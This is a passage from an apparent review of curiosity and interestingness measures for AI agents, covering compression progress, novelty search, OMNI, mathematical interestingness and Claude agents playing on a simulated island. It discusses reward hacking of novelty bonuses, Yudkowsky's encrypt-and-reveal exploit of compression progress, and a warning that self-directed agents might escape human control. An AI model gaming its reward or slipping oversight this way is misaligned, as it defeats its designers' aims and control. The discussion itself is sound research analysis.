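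*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions and found that the models chose what to work on differently from people. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Two of the recipes could be easier to work out once the player knew others. Players were not told that they would later be tested on all the potions.

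People typically worked out several recipes and then practised them in turn. They were right on 40% of their turns during the game and 64% of the time in the test on the same potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because both models found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Following learning progress would have meant switching to another potion, since progress on a solved potion is zero. Most of the models chose the same potion twice in a row more often than people did, and several favoured whichever potion came first on the menu. Telling the models to reason step by step or to behave like student participants made little difference.

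Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It learned nearly every recipe and cycled through the potions as people did, though its runs varied much less than people do. The five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well choose differently. Molinaro and colleagues also acknowledge that imitating people isn't always desirable. Their result matters most for systems that use a language model in place of human curiosity, because the model's choices may have little to do with learning.

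### Curiosity in language models

One way to give such a model better preferences is to reward it directly for learning progress, meaning how much an observation improves its predictions. Measuring this normally takes a lot of computation, because the model has to be retrained on the observation and tested again. But a language model can also improve its predictions without retraining when it is given more text as input, which researchers call in-context learning. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether this could replace the retraining.

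Their method hides one observation and checks how much worse the model then predicts everything that follows. In the formula below, $x_t$ is the hidden observation and $h_k$ is everything before time $k$:

$$r_t = \sum_{k>t}\Big[\log p(x_k \mid h_k) - \log p(x_k \mid h_k \text{ without } x_t)\Big].$$

They proved that the average of this reward approaches the information gain as the series of experiments gets longer, provided each experiment starts afresh. This doesn't hold when each action changes what the next one can do. For example, seeing where a ball is now helps predict where it will be next, even for someone who already knows how balls move, so the reward includes credit for knowing the ball's position. They also proved that no reward built from finitely many such predictions can equal information gain in every environment where actions have such effects. The chemistry system could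 therefore use the method for separate tests on fresh samples, but would need to use it cautiously on a reaction that it keeps adjusting. The proofs also assume a model whose predictions are statistically ideal, but large language models are often poorly calibrated.

In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue that most language-model agents aren't curious. Generating many varied ideas changes what an agent tries but doesn't teach it how the world responds. They set four conditions for curiosity. An agent must predict what its actions will do, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions, and keep the improvement after the text that produced it is gone. An open-ended agent must also decide for itself what to predict.

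In their example, one agent invents many hypotheses about a new material and tests them in any order. The other predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, then runs the experiment that will best tell the hypotheses apart. Only the second agent is curious in their sense. They also suggest practical checks, such as clearing an agent's context and seeing whether its predictions are still better than before. This is partly an argument about what "curious" means, and it doesn't show that sampling finds less. They say that systems such as AlphaEvolve, which generates and scores large numbers of programs, have made outstanding progress on problems that people set.

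The word "curiosity" is also common in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model typically gets a reward only if its final answer is right. If it rarely finds a right answer, it has little to learn from, and if it finds one way of answering that works, it may stop trying others. Developers can therefore add a bonus for novelty:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \beta\, R_{\text{novelty}},$$

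where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, describe several versions. Some reward individual words that the model considered unlikely. Others look at a whole chain of reasoning and reward it for differing from earlier ones, in one case only when the answer was wrong. A method called INTUITOR does nearly the reverse, using the model's confidence in its own answer as the only reward.

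These bonuses are meant to widen the range of attempts and so improve the chance of finding a rare correct answer. The size of that gain is unclear because Yang and colleagues found no study that compares the bonuses on a shared benchmark. They also warn that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text, which is a version of the noisy TV problem in which the model generates the noise itself. Amayuelas and colleagues make the related objection that the bonuses depend on the model's output, so they can rise while the model learns nothing about anything outside itself. Training schedules that introduce harder problems as the success rate rises are closer to learning progress, though people usually choose the problems.

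### Where learning progress misleads

Learning progress can mislead even a system that doesn't plan far ahead. One reason is that progress is hard to measure, and with too few tries a random task can look promising. Suppose an agent guesses coin tosses 15 times and compares its success rate on the first seven with its rate on the last eight. By chance alone, the two rates will differ by about 0.2 on average, twice the real progress on the new reaction in the earlier example. Reducing that chance difference to about 0.04 takes 200 guesses in each period.

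Estimating learning progress accurately can take more trials than the learning itself. To get a reliable reference for their experiments, Gaven and colleagues tested the agent 2,048 times on each group of goals after every 1,000 practice attempts, or at least eight tests per attempt. MAGELLAN's predictor avoids these tests, but such shortcuts don't always work. WorldLLM is a system that revises written hypotheses about its environment. Amayuelas and colleagues report that a version guided by learning progress did worse than one guided by prediction error, because the progress was hard to estimate.

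Learning progress also changes as the system learns. Past progress is only a stand-in for future progress, so a task that the system has just mastered still looks promising, while one that it is about to understand looks hopeless. A theorem that the system has failed to prove a hundred times shows as little progress as a false statement, even if the next attempt would succeed. If the system also trains its policy on learning progress, the reward for an action shrinks as the system learns from it, and the policy has to keep adapting to the changing reward. Elmoznino and colleagues avoided this by freezing the model that made the predictions, and they warn that training it together with the policy could be unstable.

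Forgetting creates a further difficulty. If an agent's success rate on a task drops from 0.9 to 0.5, its competence progress is −0.4, and an agent that seeks positive progress will stay away from exactly the skill it is losing. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign, as MAGELLAN does, so that any change attracts attention. For choosing what to practise next, this makes sense. As a total to maximize, it would be a mistake. Signed progress adds up to the final competence minus the initial competence, so losing a skill and regaining it earns nothing:

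$$(0.5-0.9) + (0.9-0.5) = 0, \qquad |0.5-0.9| + |0.9-0.5| = 0.8.$$

With absolute values, the agent gets credit for both halves of the cycle and could repeat it forever. Ignoring the sign also makes the measurement problem worse, because chance rises and falls on a random task no longer cancel out.

Even a perfect measure of learning progress would not show whether the learning is worth having. The chemistry system could spend months learning how each of its stirrers wobbles, improving steadily, and never study the catalysts. It could also memorize a printed table of random digits. Unlike fresh static, a fixed table can be learned, so the system's error would fall with every page. Compression progress would not reward memorizing the digits if the model's length is counted, because a model that has memorized them is at least as long as the table. It could still reward studying the stirrers,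 whose wobble follows a real pattern.

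## Compressibility and compression progress

A system can compress its data when it finds a regularity in them. If a reaction's speed doubles with every ten degrees of heating, the laboratory system can store that rule and a few corrections instead of every measured speed. Designers could reward compressibility, which is having data that take few bits to store. Or they could reward compression progress, which is finding a way to store the same data in fewer bits than before. The two are easy to confuse but lead to very different behavior.

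### The dark room

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) explains the difference with an agent that sees through a camera. If the agent stays in the dark, every frame is the same, so it can soon store its whole visual history in a few bits. A reward for compressibility would keep the agent there, and would encourage the laboratory system to keep weighing an empty dish.

An agent rewarded for compression progress gets reward from a dark room only until it has learned that nothing there changes. It gets none from a screen of white noise, because it never finds a shorter description of the noise. The reward comes from data whose regularities the agent doesn't know yet but can learn.

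Schmidhuber calls compressibility "beauty" and the rate at which it rises "interestingness". A song someone has just heard ten times in a row is easy to predict, so it may still be beautiful in this sense but is no longer interesting. Both quantities depend on the observer. Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied its rules, presumably because others can't find the pattern. Schmidhuber also applies the idea to science. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that compresses many observations of falling objects, and Einstein's theory compresses them further by explaining some of what Newton's law gets wrong.

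### Counting the bits

A two-part description consists of a model and the corrections needed to recover the exact data from it. Let $p$ be the model and $h$ the history of everything the system has observed. The total cost in bits is

$$C(p,h) = L(p) + L(h\mid p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model and $L(h\mid p)$ is the length of the corrections. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of a three-dimensional simulation of a room. The model specifies the shapes and surfaces, and the corrections record where the camera's images differ from the simulation.

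When the system replaces an old model with a new one, its reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}},h) - C(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

Suppose the laboratory system has a 100-bit model of a set of reactions and needs 700 bits of corrections, for a total of 800. It then finds a 150-bit model that needs only 450 bits of corrections, for a total of 600. The progress is 200 bits, because the new model is 50 bits longer but needs 250 fewer bits of corrections.

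Both models have to describe the same history. Otherwise the system could appear to make progress by moving from a difficult topic to an easy one. This flaw made the simplest learning-progress robots keep switching activities.

Random data yield no progress because there are too few short descriptions. A sequence of 800 coin tosses has $2^{800}$ possible results, but there are fewer than $2^{781}$ descriptions of 780 bits or less. Whatever method the system uses, it can therefore shorten fewer than one result in 500,000 by 20 bits or more.

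### From the definition to a working agent

Schmidhuber's agent has four parts: a store of its whole history, a learning algorithm that keeps improving the compressor, a component that calculates the bits saved and turns them into a reward, and a controller that learns which actions bring that reward.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the agent is surrounded by red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next red box. It can expect progress from a box it has never opened because it has learned which kind of box brings progress.

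In practice, the reward depends heavily on the compressor. A compressor that predicts each digit of pi from the few before it can't detect a pattern, though a short program can calculate every digit. An agent with that compressor would get no more reward from pi than from random noise. Testing each new model on the whole history also takes more computation as the history grows, so the implementations that Schmidhuber reviews used approximations based on only parts of it.

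### Predicting progress before paying for it

An agent receives the reward only after its compressor has trained on the data, but must choose what to study before then. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that a useful criterion must therefore predict progress. Training on every candidate would take too much computation, and models can deteriorate when they train on unselected data they generated themselves. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress on some data can predict how much progress remains.

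They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string $x$. This measure ignores running time, so they use a time-bounded version, $K^r(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $r$ steps. If $x$ is the first million digits of pi and there is barely time to print them, the shortest program has to contain all the digits. With more time, a much shorter program can calculate them. A graph of $K^r(x)$ against $r$, called a profile, therefore looks like a descending staircase, where each drop is a breakthrough that extra running time made possible.

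To judge something new, the system adds it to its compressed record of earlier data and examines their combined profile. Random noise adds bits that never compress. A repetitive measurement compresses on its own but doesn't help compress anything else. The most interesting addition also shortens the description of the older data, as when one new spectrum explains why several earlier reactions failed.

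The main theorem measures effort by the length of the model in bits. In the worked example, the last breakthrough came with a model of 150 bits. Suppose no model shorter than 200 bits brings any further improvement. The gap of 50 bits is the stagnation length. If $m$ is the model length at the last breakthrough, $t$ the length reached since and $n$ the length of the data, then

$$P(\text{further breakthrough}) = 2^{-(t-m)+O(\log n)}.$$

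The proof counts strings. If a string's shortest description has $k$ bits and $m$ of them describe its structure, the other $k-m$ bits are random detail, so about $2^{k-m}$ strings have a similar profile. A string with a breakthrough still to come has at least $t$ bits of structure, so there are only about $2^{k-t}$ such strings. Dividing the second number by the first gives the approximate chance of another breakthrough, $2^{-(t-m)}$. Each further bit of stagnation roughly halves this chance, and after 50 bits the formula gives about $2^{-50}$, or one in a quadrillion.

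The term $O(\log n)$ stands for an unknown factor that can grow as a power of the data's length, so we can learn little from the formula about short gaps. When the gap is measured in time, the chance falls extremely slowly rather than halving with every hour of work. This is because Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert model length into running time with the busy beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so one more bit of stagnation can correspond to an enormously longer run. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most of these running times are physically impossible.

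### How much the assumed world matters

The chance of a breakthrough also depends on the prior, which describes what data the world is likely to contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare priors by imagining a monkey at a keyboard. Under the length prior, the monkey types the data directly, so all strings of the same length are equally likely. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program that produces the data, so strings with short descriptions are more likely.

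The chance falls exponentially with the stagnation length under both priors, but the algorithmic prior is more optimistic. In the worked example, the current description has $k=600$ bits and the search has reached $t=200$. The algorithmic prior makes a further breakthrough about $k-t-1=399$ times as likely. If one comes, the expected saving is about 200 bits, compared with 2 under the length prior. Together these give the ratio of expected progress:

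$$\frac{(k-t-1)(k-t)}{4} = \frac{399\times 400}{4} = 39{,}900.$$

This ratio grows with the square of $k-t$, while the ratio of the chances grows only in proportion to $k-t$. But even a factor of 39,900 does little to offset $2^{-50}$.

A third prior, the speed prior, also makes data less likely if they take long to compute. The chance of a further breakthrough is then close to zero, because slow programs produce very little of the data the system is likely to encounter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this near-zero chance partly to the extreme running times in the theory.

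### Tests on small programs

To see whether the pattern appears at realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length for up to 100,000 steps in three simple systems. Each system could perform any computation if it had unlimited memory.

| System | How it computes | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a string and adds others at the end, depending on the first symbol deleted | About 120 million, with rules of up to 13 symbols in total |
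| Rule 110 | Updates a row of cells, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours | About 34 million, up to 25 bits long |
| Brainfuck | Runs a language with eight one-character instructions, of which the tests used seven | About 2.3 billion, up to 11 instructions long |

Many outputs came from several programs, some short but slow and others longer but faster. Herrmann and Schmidhuber used these programs to draw a real profile for each output, then measured how much progress remained at different times after the latest drop. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as more steps passed after the last drop. It was larger under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior, as the theory predicts. Results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

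The tests make the theorem more believable at ordinary running times, but the programs are tiny, and nothing in the experiments learns. The Rule 110 row had only 512 cells, joined in a ring, so it was a finite machine. Applying the results to neural networks also requires assuming that a well-calibrated system stays close to the best possible profile.

If the assumption holds, the laboratory should favor the topic with the most recent breakthrough, even if another topic once had a larger one. MAGELLAN instead bases its choice on how much its estimate of success has changed. The laboratory could measure its breakthroughs approximately by encoding each new result with the model it had just before seeing that result, and adding up the bits.

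Real-world data may differ from the output of a typing monkey. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect weather and living things to reveal new regularities at many scales, so a long record of discoveries would predict more. They don't yet have a prior that favors such data. The problems that people have worked on for decades also aren't a random sample, and people who follow a rule based on recent breakthroughs could abandon the problems that take longest to solve.

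### Encrypting data and revealing the key

Adding up Schmidhuber's reward over an agent's whole life shows which data would earn the most. If the agent starts with no data and no model, everything cancels except

$$\text{total progress} = \text{bits needed for each observation on arrival} - \text{bits needed for everything at the end}.$$

An agent that maximizes this total should look for data that take many bits to store when they arrive but few bits later. Scientific data can fit this description, but encrypted data fit it better.

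The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection at the 2009 Singularity Summit, after Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead the AI to pursue science and art. Yudkowsky replied that it would instead lead the AI to build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros with random keys and then reveal the keys.

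Suppose a device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. The stream looks random, so the agent needs a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can store the key and a short instruction to encrypt a million ones with it. If this takes 2,000 bits, the agent has made 998,000 bits of progress, or 99.8% of the maximum possible for a million bits. Real measurements rarely come close to that maximum because they contain noise that can't be compressed. The device has to generate each key itself and keep it hidden until the reveal, because the stream wouldn't look random to an agent that knew the key. With a new key each time, the agent can't learn to predict the next stream, so the reward doesn't shrink with repetition.

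*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) tests Schmidhuber's definition against a similar objection, which Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009. Rayhawk's version uses a random-number generator and later reveals its seed. If only description length counts and the agent has unlimited computing time, this trick produces no compression progress. The agent can store the start of the generator's output with an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces it. This takes about as many bits as the seed itself, so learning the seed doesn't shorten the description.

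Schmidhuber also proposes a measure that includes running time, in which making a program twice as fast counts the same as shortening it by one bit. Trying all $2^{256}$ keys then adds about 256 bits. In the example, revealing the key would reduce the total by roughly 250 bits instead of 998,000.

These calculations answer the objection only for an agent that could search through all the keys. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power. It rewards improvements in the agent's actual compressor, which will store the encrypted stream as noise until it gets the key. The objection therefore holds for any agent people could build.

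Looks suggests weighting the data by importance, so that compressing books or images of faces earns a reward and compressing these streams earns none. This would stop the original trick, but someone has to choose the weights, which brings back part of an external objective. Arbital adds that penalizing one unwanted strategy often makes a similar one the best remaining option. If the designers excluded ciphers, a device could shuffle its data by a hidden rule and reveal the rule later.

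How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A laboratory system that chooses among ordinary chemical experiments cannot build such a device, so compression progress may be a good guide for it. The same system could behave differently once it can write its own instrument software, even if it gave good results during development, when it had fewer options.

### Short descriptions and explanations

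There is some reason to hope that compression leads to descriptions that people can follow. *Driven by Compression Progress* argues that a compressor will create internal symbols for whatever recurs often, such as daylight, because reusing a symbol takes less space than storing the raw data again. People have words for many of these things.

But a description that is short for the system may not be simple in Flint's sense of being convenient for a human mind. People explain new things through concepts they already have, and a compressor can use different ones. Suppose the laboratory system has invented 4,096 chemical features. It can name each one in 12 bits, so it can describe a new reaction by three features in 36 bits. A chemist who doesn't know the features would first have to learn what all three mean, and each might take pages to explain.

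The two-part code does include the length of the feature definitions, but it counts them only once, so they add little per reaction when there are thousands of reactions. A chemist who wants to understand just one reaction must first learn all of those features. This difference can be large even when every definition is available. The shortest edition of the Riemann proof was likewise not the most readable one.

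A short program can also take too many steps for anyone to follow in their head. Schmidhuber's penalty for running time discourages slow programs only weakly, since a program that runs a thousand times longer can offset the penalty by being just ten bits shorter. To reward explanations that people can easily follow, designers would have to penalize the effort a person needs to understand them, which requires a model of what people already know and find easy to think about.

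## Interestingness judged by models of human taste

Rewarding learning progress or compression progress could keep the laboratory system studying its wobbling stirrers for months, since neither measures whether a subject is worth learning about. People judge this all the time, but nobody has written down the rule they use. One response is to reward a system for doing anything new. Another is to use a language model to judge which subjects are worth learning about, since it has trained on a lot of writing about what people find interesting or dull.

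### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took the first approach. They started from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly makes altered copies of the best ones. Their candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Ordinarily, the best candidate would be the one that stops nearest the goal. In novelty search, it is the one whose behavior differs most from what other candidates have done:

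$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $x$ is the candidate's behavior, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ behaviors most similar to $x$ in the current population and an archive of earlier ones, and $d$ is the distance between two behaviors. In the maze, a behavior is the point where the robot stops. Candidates with high enough novelty go into the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviors it has already found.

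The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. The same algorithm solved it in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the goal, and in 4 of 40 when it chose candidates at random. In the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-driven version always succeeded, but took about 18,000 and 56,000 trials on average, respectively.

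Lehman and Stanley explain this by arguing that the stepping stones to a hard goal often don't resemble it. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, people have to push their fingers together, which seems to trap them more tightly. A two-legged robot rewarded for distance may learn to fall as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. Under novelty search, the robot runs out of new ways to fall and eventually has to take a step. The laboratory's search for a catalyst could have the same problem if the compound that leads to a good catalyst is itself a poor one.

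Novelty search still depended partly on the goal, though, because the researchers described each behavior by the robot's final position, which is what matters in a maze. When they used only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search's success also depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard maze, so that the robot could wander into the empty space outside, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for the goal-driven version. A robot could keep earning novelty by reaching new spots outside the maze, without learning to steer around anything.

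In a chemistry laboratory, the system could forever produce new but uninteresting results by mixing the same two liquids in slightly different proportions. Someone has to decide, largely by taste, which differences matter.

### OMNI

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, gave this decision to a language model. Their system trains an agent as follows:

1. Start with a pool of tasks described in words, such as "collect wood".
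2. Test the agent regularly and estimate its learning progress on each task from recent changes in its success rate.
3. Give the language model a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
4. Multiply the weight of every task that the model calls boring by 0.001.
5. Choose practice tasks at random in proportion to their weights, and train the agent on them.

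The penalty in step 4 has a large effect. Suppose the agent is making equal progress on one interesting task and 90 boring ones. Learning progress alone would give the interesting task 1/91 of the practice, or about 1%. With the penalty, its share is $1/(1+90\times0.001)$, or about 92%.

The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. The table shows how many tasks the agent had learned by the end of a typical run. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two environments, or at least 60% of the time in the third.

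| Environment | Possible tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers added the boring tasks themselves. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, along with 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. OMNI learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. It did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' judgment of which tasks were interesting. OMNI also beat learning progress when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or reworded versions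 of them. These results show that a language model can recognize obvious repetition, which requires only a little taste.

In the kitchen, GPT-4 wrote both the tasks and the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The two comparison methods used randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. Some of OMNI's advantage there probably came from suggesting tasks the agent could do, whether or not people would find them interesting.

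Zhang and colleagues expect any interestingness model to show flaws once a system optimizes against it, and they suggest correcting the model with further human feedback.

OMNI used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In 2024 Maxence Faldor and colleagues extended it in OMNI-EPIC, which creates tasks and also writes the code for new environments to train in. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, list several systems that followed in 2025. Absolute Zero generates its own reasoning problems and checks them by running code. OS-Genesis creates training tasks for agents that operate computer interfaces, and scores the resulting sequences of actions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent that proposes its own tasks and keeps its memory in files. Checking by code is more reliable than asking a language model, but it only establishes whether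 a solution works, so a system can still spend its time correctly solving uninteresting problems.

### Learning what mathematicians find interesting

Mathematics is a good place to study this problem, since a proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha et al., 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory from a few starting definitions. At each step, the program can define a new concept, state a conjecture or send a conjecture to an automatic prover. For example, one rule for defining concepts puts "there exists" in front of a variable. Applying it to $z$ in $x\times z=y$ gives "there exists a $z$ such that $x\times z=y$", which means that $x$ divides $y$.

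The number of possible concepts grows very quickly, so the program must choose which ones to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues score each new concept with a short Python program, which can use features such as how many steps it took to build the concept and how many known examples fit it. They search for a good scoring program by having a language model write variations on the best ones so far. Each candidate guides exploration for up to a minute at a time, and its score is the number of items on a fixed list that the exploration reaches. For number theory, the list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook.

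Starting from basic arithmetic, random exploration reached about 4 items on the list, and a handwritten scoring rule that rewarded novelty did about as well. The best handwritten rule, which favored concepts that take few steps to build, reached 9. The best evolved programs reached 24 on average.

The system started with only zero, equality and the operation of adding one, and rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. It went on from basic arithmetic to powers and prime numbers. It found few of the listed conjectures, and it rated equality so highly that it produced many redundant statements. By the time it reached prime numbers, its theory had usually grown too large for it to do much with them.

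The method also has a step similar to Flint's factorization. Every eight rounds, a language model extracts useful pieces of code from the best-scoring programs and adds them to a library for later programs to reuse. Programs evolved with the library were easier to read than those evolved without it. But the library raised the final score from only one of the three starting points. Progress from the other two stalled early, apparently because the language model kept reusing the same pieces.

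The evolved measures still depend on an external objective, since the textbook determines which ones survive. A measure that led to a valuable concept missing from the textbook would get no credit. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn to rediscover concepts people already know, but leaves open whether the same measures would be useful for finding new ones.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) learned more directly from mathematicians' choices. The Lean library Mathlib records three kinds of choice: which theorems contributors describe as a file's main results, which appear on curated lists, and which have names. Gangloff computed features of each theorem and its proof, such as the length of the statement and the number of subfields the proof draws on, and fitted a weight to each feature. For comparison, a language model rated how significant mathematicians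 would find each theorem.

The table shows how often each method gave a higher rank to a theorem that people had singled out than to another from the same subfield. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the theorem and proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Both together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

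When the language model was also given the proof, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Memory of famous papers doesn't seem to explain its success, since it was slightly better at picking the results that authors stated in their introductions on papers posted after its release than on earlier ones.

Mathematicians also agreed more than one might expect. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds of choice. It gave higher scores to theorems with a short statement and a long proof that built on many earlier results from several subfields. Separate weights for algebra, probability and other subfields didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors' tastes differed only slightly.

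Two further tests went less well. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. With the most trivial variants removed, the language model that served as judge picked the real theorem in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. The features found the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing, when they couldn't use the text before it in its file. With that text they seemed to do better, but only because it leads up to the real theorem.

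For new definitions, the language model ranked the important ones higher only 55% of the time. Ranking definitions by how often later work used them did better, at 68%, but a system deciding what to define doesn't have that information yet.

These weaknesses matter because a system exploring by itself constantly has to choose between close variants and invent definitions. OMNI's language model could easily dismiss "collect seven wood", but the judge in Gangloff's tests had much more trouble with the mathematical equivalent. That judge was an open model from 2024, so current models may do better. Gangloff points out that nobody had compared the taste of agents like OMNI with what people select.

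### Whose taste should count

Judging interestingness by human taste has a safety advantage. If the laboratory system chooses topics that chemists find interesting, chemists are more likely to read its reports, understand them and notice when something is wrong. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, people are more likely to remain observers who can learn from what the system produces. Gangloff's results suggest that models have a fairly consistent human taste to imitate, at least in mathematics. But people also find poisons and explosives interesting, so a system with an accurate model of their taste would still need separate limits on what it may make.

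Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI's approach has worked in practice but doubt that it will generalize. A language model in this role predicts what a person would want to learn next. Machines learn differently from people and know different things, so a topic that teaches a person a great deal may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa. Current language models also have no special access to what they themselves are about to understand. In areas that people haven't explored, a model has little human judgment to imitate and may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

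OMNI partly answers the point about different learners, because it measures the agent's learning progress separately and uses the language model only to choose among learnable tasks. The difficulty remains for tasks that look dull to people but would teach the machine a lot, because OMNI multiplies their weight by 0.001, which practically removes them. A model of human taste might classify a faint, irregular drift in the laboratory's instruments as a nuisance, even if it were the first sign of an unknown reaction.

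The argument about unexplored areas is stronger, and Gangloff's results on definitions support it. A new definition takes mathematics into an unexplored area, and the language model did little better than guessing on definitions. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's alternative also has trouble in such areas. Past compression progress can predict future progress only under assumptions about the data, and it doesn't indicate whether people will want the results.

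A designer could use human taste to choose the general area and the system's own progress to choose experiments within it. The system could then investigate the instrument drift while working on catalysts, but the designer would still have to decide what it should do when the most informative experiments are outside that area.

### Agents left to play

OMNI's language model chose from tasks for an agent that already had a training program. Cloos and colleagues went further and left language-model agents without a task on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its working memory but kept any notes it had written. Each session began with the word "Begin", and a program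 prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped.

The agents built towers, climbed, drew pictures with the cubes, bowled the rock at them and tested the island's physics. Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play in this behavior: the agents made up their own rules, returned to activities with variations, pretended that objects were something else, and pursued goals that served no further purpose. One agent recorded 50 juggling catches in a row, then found that the catches had been too quick to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

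The agents also learned from their play. Given an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of 13 agents new to the island. Twelve cubes make only two such towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers erased this trick from one agent's notes, its typical result fell from six towers to two. Six agents discovered that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known.

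Notes could also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased that note. When tested on building the single tallest tower, experienced agents did no better overall than new ones.

Some agents drifted from one variation to the next. One drew a different figure with its cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform. This resembles novelty search outside the maze, except that people would recognize every picture. A taste learned from human writing made the agent's variations more appealing but didn't help it progress.

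The agents had some direction from a file that described them as curious, easily bored and in love with learning. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file, but they tested what agents had learned only in the thirteen that had it. The tests therefore show what agents can learn when someone tells them to be curious and lets them decide the rest.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish this kind of engineered curiosity from a real interest in a task for its own sake. They expect engineered curiosity to be useful because it can lead agents to try more strategies. They are more worried about agents with real interests of their own, which might enjoy work that is useless or far from what people asked for, and might escape human control. An agent that sets its own goals and writes its own reward functions could also diverge so far that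 it stops being useful.

Franceschelli and Musolesi don't test this warning about possible systems. The agent that spent 25 sessions drawing pictures is a mild example of the uselessness they describe. Cloos and colleagues share the concern about control, writing that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions. They recommend keeping it inside monitored, isolated environments like theirs. No one told their agents to stop a game, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have.

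## Empowerment, or keeping options open

A model of human taste has to be learned from people, so it is least reliable where people have explored least. Empowerment avoids this problem because it depends only on what an agent's actions can do. A laboratory system has a lot of empowerment when its shelves are full and its instruments work, whatever it later decides to study, and very little when it is locked out of the laboratory.

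Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the empowerment measure in 2005. They argued that creatures with very different needs often benefit from having more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live long enough to reach more places, and money gives a person more opportunities. An agent that seeks options for their own sake could therefore do well before it knows what it will need them for.

### Counting options in bits

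Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Empowerment applies it to an agent's actions and the state of the world afterwards. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the definition, which in a slightly shorter notation is

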